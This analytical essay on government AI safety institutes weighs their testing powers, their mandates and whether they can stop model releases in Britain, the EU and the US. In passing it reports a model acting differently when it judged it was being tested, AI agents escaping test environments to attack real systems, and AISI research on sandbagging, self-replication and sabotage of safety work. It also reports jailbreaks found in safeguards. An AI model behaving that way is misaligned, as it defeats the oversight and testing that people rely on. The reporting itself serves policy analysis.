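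AI testers face the same choice when they decide how much testing is enough. Suppose a model fails a hacking test twelve times out of twelve. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Lowering that ceiling to 1 percent would take about 300 failures in a row, or roughly $50,000 in model use at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Whether 22 percent is low enough depends on how much damage a success would do and what further testing would cost, so the testers can't decide it from statistics alone.

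In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them. AISI could follow this advice by reporting "somewhere between 0 and 22 percent" instead of "unable to do it". The range would help a minister, but the testers would still have chosen which dangers to look for.

The 1983 committee accepted that assessors must choose between plausible assumptions when the data are inconclusive. Its more practical remedy was for agencies to write guidelines for those choices in advance. A minister could likewise announce, before any test, what success rate on a given task would be unacceptable. The testers would then apply a threshold that an elected politician had set and would have to defend.

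### Who can stop a release

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests for the state? | AISI, by agreement | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints, by legal right | CAISI, by agreement |
| Who first decides that a risk is acceptable? | The developer | The developer | The developer, sometimes after government requests |
| Who can overrule the developer? | Nobody, under any law made for AI | The Commission | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
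| What explanation does the public get? | Whatever AISI publishes | Formal decisions that EU courts can review | Very little |

British ministers founded AISI to assess risks. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called a better understanding of advanced systems "the first step", which would inform later policy. Three years on, AISI still cannot compel access to a model or stop its release. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" cyber rating under its own safety framework, so the company set the threshold, applied it and decided it could launch the model anyway.

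The EU's AI Act gives the Commission much more power. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are not enough to check compliance, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert.

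When an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing evaluators access.

However, the Act does not make developers wait for approval before they release a model, so the Commission's tests may come after people have started using it. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, each company that signs also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission can then challenge how the company has applied them. By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how boldly it will use them.

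In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

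CAISI's part in such decisions is not publicly known. It seems the natural source of technical evidence for them, since it tests frontier models and belongs to the department that imposed the controls. Its findings may have been decisive, or officials may have relied on other intelligence. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether a CAISI test prompted the June withdrawal, what result would have prevented it, or whether new tests justified ending it.

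CAISI can be open about its testing when it chooses. In September 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with enough information about its methods for readers to dispute the results. A company that loses a product for nearly three weeks has a stronger claim to such an explanation than readers of a general comparison of models.

### Britain's promised law

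Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, promised only to look for suitable legislation. In its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to a briefing by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

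"Statutory footing" has had several meanings in this debate. Peter Kyle, quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, used it about companies' voluntary codes, which he wanted to turn into legal duties to release safety data. A law could also give AISI a statutory footing by stating only that the institute exists and what it is for, but AISI would still depend on developers' consent. ControlAI wants Parliament to make AISI an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Its briefing cites the government's promise in support, but ministers could keep that promise without giving AISI any power over companies.

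The government was at one stage drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it by at least a year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By December 2026 ministers were not committed to either bill.

The subject returned to Parliament in September 2026, after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Burnham about it in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. At an event in Parliament on 7 September, speakers called for a statutory footing for AISI and for licensing of advanced AI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation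 to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Licensing would reverse the present position by requiring developers to get permission before release.

### Two committees, two kinds of regulator

A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report follows a fourteen-month inquiry and draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and none coordinating them. It called for an AI bill, bans on the most dangerous uses, strong penalties and a new regulator. The regulator would cover the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) notes in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee also wanted more responsibility placed on developers, who can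 often pass liability to the businesses that use their systems.

The committee's examples are weak support for turning AISI into the regulator. They include sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, systems that flag workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. A regulator for those harms would need experts in discrimination and data protection more than people who can attack a simulated network. Most of the harm also depends on how a prison or an employer uses a system, which a test before release may not reveal.

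Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* on 8 October that the UK government had still not agreed how far any rules should go or which risks they should cover. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more specific, listing ten gaps in its "Guardrails for growth" report, which concentrates on frontier models. The gaps are easier to compare when grouped by what closing each one would change.

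| What is missing | Gaps in the committee's list |
|---|---|
| Information about the danger | Statutory access to models; independent verification of safety claims; safety evidence before release; compulsory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| A decision on acceptable risk | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds |
| Power to act on that decision | Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use; power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for irreversible releases |
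| Remedies after harm | Liability and redress |

Five of the ten gaps concern information, and Parliament could close them without giving AISI any say over releases. The power to halt deployment is different, because someone has to decide when to use it. Safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, are also different, because nobody can recall the copies if a test later reveals a danger.

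The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a developer assess a model differently. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the developer's decision would stand. The committee would let ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, which is close to the division drawn in 1983. This makes AISI's lack of democratic authority less of a problem, because AISI would not be choosing the threshold.

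The report also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. British employers already have a general duty to protect workers, which inspectors enforce without approving every workplace in advance. A similar duty for AI would need an enforcer, which could rely on AISI's tests without being part of AISI. MPs acknowledged that no single measure would be enough and that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, so they also called for an international convention.

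### The institute's warning to the prime minister

Eleven days after that report, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks. He asked them to publish it, and it appeared the next day, 30 November, while he was giving evidence to MPs.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more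 capable systems.

These are assessments, but the last one comes close to a recommendation. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is a reason to stop development only if developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it. Someone who thinks governments should have to show that it is dangerous could accept the same assessment and let development continue. Choosing who has the burden of proof is a decision about acceptable risk, and it matters most when the assessors are as uncertain as AISI's directors were.

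The letter is also the best evidence that advice from inside government can reach the top of government quickly. Burnham quoted its conclusion to MPs the day after it was dated and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during its G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

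Burnham offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation but did not require them to accept it. He also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no figure for AISI's share, though even £50 million would be most of the institute's annual budget. The one bill he promised to pass, on cyber security, puts duties on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. It would better prepare likely targets for an attack but would not give anyone power over a model that could help carry one out.

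Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "principles are not laws". Then, in a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on mandatory testing. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The headline of Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) puts the minister's position more bluntly.

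Reynolds has a point about access. Britain could require by law that models be tested before they are sold there, but a company could respond by not selling its model in Britain. In 2024 Meta kept the image-reading versions of its Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a much smaller market. Britain also couldn't easily inspect a model that an American company uses only internally.

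But Britain has already lost access without passing any law. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI under the voluntary system, and Washington's June order cut off British users along with everyone else. The useful comparison is therefore between the access Britain would lose by legislating and the access it may lose anyway. Reynolds's argument is also much stronger against a demanding licensing system than against a narrow duty to let AISI test models already on sale in Britain, which would place little burden on developers.

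### Should AISI become the regulator?

The case for giving AISI the power to decide has three premises:

- Whoever decides on a release has to understand the evidence about its dangers.
- In British government, most of the people who can test frontier models work at AISI.
- Companies and ministers can ignore advice, and are most tempted to when following it would be expensive.

A regulator needs to understand the evidence, but checking a test takes fewer people than designing and running one, so a separate regulator could manage with a small technical staff. It would have to recruit them from the same pool as AISI, and might well recruit them from AISI itself. That is a serious drawback of having two bodies in a country with perhaps a few hundred suitable people.

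The danger that people will ignore advice is a good reason to give somebody binding power, but it doesn't have to be the testers. AISI's staff are experts in what models can do wrong, but a release decision also depends on what hospitals, businesses and researchers would lose if the model stayed off the market. Parliament could give the power to a minister or another regulator, who might be better placed to consider those losses.

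People who would keep the roles apart rely on different premises:

- AISI learns a lot from what developers choose to share.
- Developers would share less with a body that could fine them or block their products.
- A body that acts on its own tests has a reason to defend them when somebody finds a mistake.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's pre-release tests, which depend on developers' cooperation, have found dozens of vulnerabilities. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to make its engineers point out where the model's defences seem weakest.

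Separating the regulator from AISI would not solve this by itself. If AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator, developers would treat the two bodies as one, but if it passed on nothing, it might have to keep quiet about a danger the regulator could have stopped. The law would need to define which findings AISI has to report, perhaps any result above a published danger threshold, and let it keep the rest confidential.

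The worry about self-defence is more persuasive. AISI has been open about faults in its tests, including the setup error on Zero Energy. It can admit them fairly easily because no company's product depends on its verdict. If it had used the Zero Energy result to block GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's lawyers would have attacked the setup error first, and AISI's staff would have had a reason to say less about it.

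The case for separating testing from release decisions depends mainly on how much developers hold back from an enforcer and how often decision-makers ignore an adviser, both of which can be measured. Suppose testers would detect 80 percent of dangerous models with developers' full cooperation, but only 60 percent if developers saw them as enforcers. A single body that tested models and blocked every dangerous one it detected would stop 60 percent of dangerous releases. If the testers instead advised a separate decision-maker who acted on 70 percent of their warnings, the two bodies would stop 56 percent. If the decision-maker acted on 90 percent, they would stop 72 percent. These figures are invented and leave out false alarms.

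### What older regulators and investigators show

The Volkswagen emissions scandal supports parts of both cases. American regulators had their own vehicle laboratories and the power to keep a car off the market, but for years Volkswagen fooled their tests with software that reduced emissions only when it detected a test. Researchers at West Virginia University, who had no legal powers, found the higher emissions by measuring them on the road. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering other explanations.

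The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after California's regulator had repeated the measurements and federal and state officials had refused to approve its next diesel models. An outside tester had found what the regulators' own tests missed, but the company confessed only under pressure from a regulator that had a laboratory and could refuse approval. AI testing faces a worryingly similar problem, since Mythos 5 also behaved differently depending on whether it classified its situation as a simulation, though nobody had programmed it to cheat.

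Aviation offers good evidence that people share less information with a body that can punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and controllers to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. The following year the FAA had NASA, which had no power over them, collect the reports instead and remove the names. The system still runs and has received well over a million reports. However, a company protecting a valuable product may be less forthcoming than a pilot who feels guilty about a mistake, so the effect on AI developers could be smaller or larger.

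Aviation also shows what can happen when a regulator does not act on advice. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of a binding order. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

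Investigators can have a legal right to evidence without having enforcement powers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is a unit inside a ministry, as AISI is, but the law gives its inspectors access to wreckage, records and witnesses. It also protects them from instructions about how to run an investigation. The inspectors cannot ground an aircraft, but whoever receives one of their safety recommendations has 90 days to say what they will do, or why they will do nothing.

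Parliament could give AISI similar rights without making it a regulator. The deadline would have to be much shorter, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after AISI's main tests ended. A duty to reply would not have saved the passengers near Paris if the FAA had written back to defend its informal agreement. Somebody outside AISI would still need the power to stop a release in the rare case that a developer rejects a serious warning.

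## Whether delegation raises or lowers the priority of safety

AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so it makes AI safer only when its findings persuade a company or a minister to act. An institute may also change how much the rest of the government worries about AI, either by reminding ministers of dangers they would rather put off or by letting them feel that somebody is already handling those dangers. People cite the same few institutes as evidence for both views, often because they measure different things or mean different harms by "safety".

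### Measuring the priority of safety

A government gives safety priority when it accepts less of something else it wants, such as growth or good relations with AI companies, in order to prevent harm. Nobody can observe that willingness directly, but four things give some indication of it:

- the wording of the institute's mandate
- the share of money and staff that goes to safety
- what the institute studies and publishes
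- whether its findings change anyone's decisions

An institute's mandate is the weakest evidence of how much priority a government gives safety, because a minister can rewrite it quickly and the staff may carry on as before. Spending is better evidence, but the amount spent on safety and its share of the AI budget can move in opposite directions. If a government raises its safety spending from 10 to 20 while its whole AI budget grows from 100 to 400, the spending doubles but the share halves. Its institute can run more tests, but safety has become a smaller part of what the government wants from AI.

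Publications show how staff have used their mandate, except where the work is secret. A changed decision is the most convincing evidence, particularly if the change delayed somebody or cost them money. But it is easy to credit the change to the wrong cause, since companies and ministers usually have several reasons for what they do.

### Bias or catastrophe

Some critics of the institutes think of safety as stopping AI systems from discriminating against people, invading their privacy or misleading them. Others mostly want to prevent attacks with many victims or a loss of human control over AI. An institute can do much more about one set of problems while dropping the other, so the two groups can disagree about whether the same reform raised or lowered the priority of safety.

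At first, British ministers wanted AISI to cover both present and future harms. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute's guidance for researchers, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, likewise defined AI safety as protecting society from both kinds of harm. The US institute also began with a broad mission, covering national security, public safety and individual rights.

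### Why an institute might raise the priority

Supporters of delegation argue that elections lead governments to give too little weight to rare disasters. They say a body with a safety mandate will draw attention to those dangers anyway, and that people in power will act on its findings.

There is good evidence for the claim about elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. Ministers' short terms make this worse. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a minister who serves three years has a 97 percent chance of leaving office before it happens.

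The best objection is that AI is no longer neglected like a forgotten flood defence. In October 2026, a week before the Budget, the British government announced £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for an AI-assisted "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). An elected government was therefore funding protection against a biological attack before one had happened.

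However, it was doing so in a year when AI had become visibly frightening. According to The Straits Times, Burnham told MPs that the subject had grown in importance at an "unbelievable" speed since July, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Voters and ministers may respond well to dangers that give early warnings. The argument for a specialised body is stronger for dangers that don't, such as a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious damage.

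An independent research body may press the dangers of AI harder than a minister would, because its staff have usually chosen the job out of worry about them and their careers depend more on the subject. But researchers prefer questions they can answer. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests, while its work on how society would cope with widespread AI was only beginning. A danger that is hard to test could get less attention than it deserves while officials elsewhere assume that the institute is dealing with it.

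The claim that people will act on the findings is the weakest part of the argument, because nothing obliges them to. Supporters can reply that ministers who pay for expert advice and companies that volunteer for testing presumably want to know the results. That is plausible when a flaw takes a day to fix, but less so when it would keep a valuable product off the market.

### Why it might lower the priority

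Critics worry most about false reassurance. A minister can answer any question about AI risk by pointing to an institute with a hundred specialists, and other departments may decide that the subject is no longer their responsibility. Ministers can also easily rewrite the institute's mandate if it becomes inconvenient, and can ignore its findings because it has no powers.

Other departments might have done even less without an institute, which counts against the worry about false reassurance. AISI also creates work for them. Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, describes exercises and briefings that helped officials across government plan for more capable AI. In the October package, £295 million of the money for AI-related threats went to programmes outside AISI. This is further evidence against the critics, because it shows that ministers did not think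 one institute was enough, whatever effect AISI had on their sense of urgency.

Ministers can easily change an institute's mandate, but they can change their own departments' priorities just as easily, so this is a reason to establish the institute in statute rather than abolish it. Elected politicians should also have some say in which risks a public body studies. An institute may keep doing most of its old work under a new mandate, because its staff still have the same skills and care about the same problems.

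A company often has its own reasons to act on bad news, even if a research body has no power to make it do so. It does not want criminals to use its product or hackers to embarrass it. Critics therefore need to show that decision-makers reject findings in the cases that matter, not just that they are free to.

### Four bodies before and after

| Measure | AISI, renamed in February 2025 | CAISI, renamed in June 2025 | Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 | Alan Turing Institute, which turned to defence in 2025 |
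|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Dropped bias, added crime, kept loss of control | Dropped individual rights, added foreign AI and foreign regulation | New; covers the risks of advanced AI | Puts resilience, security and defence first |
| Money | £66 million in 2025/26; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year before and after | C$50 million, then another C$50 million | Same core grant |
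| Studies | More on crime and on controlling AI, less on bias | More on foreign models | Grants for work on both bias and catastrophe | Less on ethics and digital policy |
| Decisions changed | Companies fixed safeguards; the prime minister quoted its warning | OpenAI fixed flaws in a product | No public example | No public example |

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and creating child sexual abuse images. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to UK Parliament, he added that the new name better reflected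 the priorities the institute's team had always had.

He was right that freedom of speech had not been one of AISI's original priorities, but wrong about bias, at least on paper. The UK government's 2023 policy paper introducing the institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things AISI would test. AISI had also published an early example, in which a model gave a fictional teenager different career advice depending on how rich the parents were.

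The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, makes a closer comparison possible.

| Subject | Priorities in November 2023 | Agenda in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Included | Included |
| Other crime | Barely mentioned | Has its own team |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included, with detailed plans |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Included |
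| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included |
| Effects on jobs, markets and infrastructure | Not a testing priority | New activity for 2025 |
| Privacy | Included | Not one of the main subjects |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded by ministers |

AISI's work on loss of control had become much more specific. The institute had built 50 tasks related to whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. It also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and whether models might sabotage safety research. It published a study of such sabotage in April 2026. In a letter to the Commons science committee, released by UK Parliament, Kyle had said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals, so ministers had not confined the institute to ordinary security threats.

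AISI also kept more of its social research than its new name suggests. Beaumont mentions a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science* in 2025. The new work on society covered overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from labour market changes.

AISI's grants moved in the same direction. In May 2024 ministers offered up to £8.5 million for research on how society could adapt to AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects that won the first awards. Their subjects include AI risk training for union workers, the privacy problems of wearable devices, and AI in judges' decisions. Each project received at most £200,000, so the awards totaled at most £4 million.

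AISI announced these awards seven weeks after the renaming, but the programme began well before it. The awards show that the institute kept a commitment it had made under its old name, but they are poor evidence of what it would have chosen after the change.

The later programmes are more informative. In March 2025 AISI opened a £5 million fund for research into security threats, such as failures in critical systems and the misuse of AI, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports. That summer it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

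By February 2026 the Alignment Project had grown to £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so a company whose models AISI tests was helping to pay for AISI's largest safety grants. The money still went to one of the central problems for people who fear catastrophe, so by their measure safety research gained from AISI's change of name.

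HM Treasury's announcement also gives AISI an additional £120 million. It does not specify the period, but over four years this would add £30 million a year, a 50% increase on the flat £60 million a year in the earlier plans.

People who worry about discrimination have good reason to see the AI Safety Institute's change of remit as a loss. Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, reports that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. Birtwhistle also said it was unclear whether they still had a plan to deal with such harms.

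Kyle told the committee in his letter that his department handled bias through other programmes. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that offered £400,000 when it opened in 2023, and work on AI assurance, which means ways of checking that systems are trustworthy. The competition's entire budget was less than 1 percent of AISI's annual funding. The department ceased to exist in July 2026. Other bodies, including the equality and data protection regulators, still deal with discrimination by AI systems, but they do not have AISI's testers.

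### The American centre gets new tasks

The US institute had focused on understanding AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and examined new models with AISI before their release.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025 and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out CAISI's tasks. Some, such as testing models by agreement and developing voluntary standards, continue the old work. Others reflect the new administration's priorities. CAISI is to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and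 "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

CAISI's work on foreign regulation is hard to describe as safety work under either definition. If the Trump administration thinks another country's safety law is too strict, CAISI, which tests American models, may have to help argue against that law. CAISI can still test models well, but safety has to compete with another aim inside the same small office.

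CAISI must also focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Depending on how officials read this phrase, it could keep testers away from speculation or stop them from looking for a danger until it has appeared. In June 2025 many people would have called loss of control speculative. That is much harder to justify after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked real systems.

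Testing continued after the announcement but its purpose changed, so two early reactions that seem contradictory both have a point. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

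The budget is less encouraging, because Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024 and the centre still gets about that much, even though AI has become far more capable and far more important to the American economy. Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. CAISI still does testing, but there is little sign that its existence has led the government as a whole to give safety more weight.

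### Canada builds a safety institute

Canada allows a different comparison because it had no safety institute before November 2024. In the new institute's research programme, CIFAR gives grants to Canadian and foreign experts, while the National Research Council carries out projects on the government's priorities. An advisory group on safe and secure AI helps choose the research subjects.

CIFAR's part of the programme has funded research on both kinds of harm. Its first awards, in 2025, went to ten small projects. It later set up two larger networks, one to help courts handle AI-generated evidence and the other to reduce AI systems' bias against dialects. Britain's AISI would be unlikely to fund a dialect project now. But CIFAR and the Canadian institute also support AISI's Alignment Project, so they have not chosen to address bias instead of catastrophic harm.

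Delegation may partly explain this breadth. CIFAR normally lets scientists propose subjects, and nobody has publicly told it to leave bias out. Politics may also explain it, since Canadian ministers have been less hostile to such research than the Trump administration and may be content to fund it.

The institute's public output has consisted mainly of grants, research and joint work with foreign institutes. Canada has no published equivalent of AISI's long series of frontier model tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, says that the June 2026 strategy gives the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparency evaluations" of models. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Federation's response to Canada's new National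 AI Strategy* (2026) calls these "transparent evaluations". The institute could need quite different staff depending on whether it is meant to check how open a model's developer is, as the first phrase suggests, or to test models openly, as the second suggests.

The government evidently thought the institute worth continuing, and the extra money doubled its total funding, but safety's share of Canada's planned AI spending barely changed. The 2024 federal budget gave the institute C$50 million of the C$2.4 billion it set aside for AI, or 2.1 percent. The 2026 strategy, which came after more than a year of the institute's work, gives it another C$50 million out of about C$2.3 billion, or 2.2 percent.

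Even that comparison leaves out the strategy's promised privacy and online safety laws and its planned certification scheme for trusted AI, which may protect people at little cost to the federal budget. C$50 million may also be as much as a young institute can spend well. Still, the figures do not support the hope that a safety institute will gradually persuade its government to change the balance of its spending.

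### Ethics and policy research at the Turing

The Alan Turing Institute had a larger role in safety before it turned to defence. It was a partner in the 2024 grants programme, according to UKTN's *UK offers £8.5m for AI safety research grants* (2024), and its researchers advised public bodies on the ethics of using AI. In its 2023 plan for AISI, the British government named the Turing among the organisations whose work on social harms it would build on.

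Much of that research was already at risk before Kyle wrote to the institute. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the projects the Turing expected to close or pause included ones on social bias in AI, human rights and democracy, and a global approach to AI ethics. Although the turn to defence did not cause these cuts, it made the subjects harder to revive, given ministers' alleged lack of interest in digital policy.

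Research on misuse by hostile people did better. In April 2025 a Turing team won one of AISI's 20 grants to study how AI-generated disinformation could contribute to public disorder after a security incident. That subject fits easily with the institute's new focus on national resilience, unlike a study of whether a council's own software treats tenants unfairly.

British ministers removed bias from AISI's work in February 2025 and pressed the Alan Turing Institute towards defence five months later. Each decision was easier to defend if another body would do the neglected work, but that work had become a lower priority at both institutes. These decisions are the best British evidence for critics' worry that delegation gives false reassurance. However, the evidence concerns the everyday harms of AI, not the catastrophic ones, on which the government was spending more.

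The loss to research may be smaller than the loss to these two institutes. Universities still study AI ethics, partly through publicly funded programmes such as Responsible AI UK, and staff who left the Turing may have taken their projects with them. University researchers are also freer to criticise ministers, but they are less likely to see unreleased models, and ministers are less likely to seek their advice.

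### Findings that changed decisions

The clearest examples come from AISI's tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Beaumont writes revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks". A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal one works for many different requests.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its users. An intruder who combined them with another attack could have taken over a session and impersonated the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration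 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company redesigned part of its safeguards after the testers found a universal jailbreak.

The companies and the institutes all benefit from describing their cooperation as productive. But their accounts are specific, and OpenAI's included admitting a serious flaw in its own product. The flaws found in ChatGPT Agent are also evidence that useful safety testing continued after CAISI was renamed, since the product came out later.

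It is harder to find an expensive decision that an institute changed. No company is publicly known to have delayed a release because of AISI's or CAISI's findings. It may have happened, because a company that spent an extra two weeks fixing a flaw would have little reason to announce it. CAISI's part in the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is unknown, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra soon after AISI's most alarming test.

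A company's incentives could explain the difference. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident that would cost its developer £100 million and everyone else £10 billion. The developer's expected loss is £1 million, so it will spend £50,000 on a fix. It will not delay the launch at a cost of £20 million, even though the total expected loss, including everyone else's, is £101 million. In this example, voluntary cooperation works well until a safety measure costs more than the developer's own expected loss.

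AISI's influence on ministers is just as hard to judge. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter, which Burnham read from on 30 November, may have changed government policy, but other events may have influenced it too. The letter is dated 29 November, and The Straits Times reports that Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before. His government had been preparing for the G20 presidency since at least October. A cyberattack had also just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI.

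The letter therefore probably strengthened a policy that Burnham was already developing. That is still valuable, because a prime minister who wants to persuade sceptical governments needs evidence from somebody other than campaigners and AI companies, and AISI had spent three years gathering it. Burnham also passed on the directors' uncertainty, which politicians often leave out. But no British law has followed from AISI's findings, and ministers rejected compulsory testing within a week of the letter.

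Supporters of delegation are thus right that people act on an institute's findings when doing so requires little of them. For more demanding decisions, the record so far fits the critics' account better, although the extra £120 million for AISI was not a trivial response to its testers' reports.

### Changes of government

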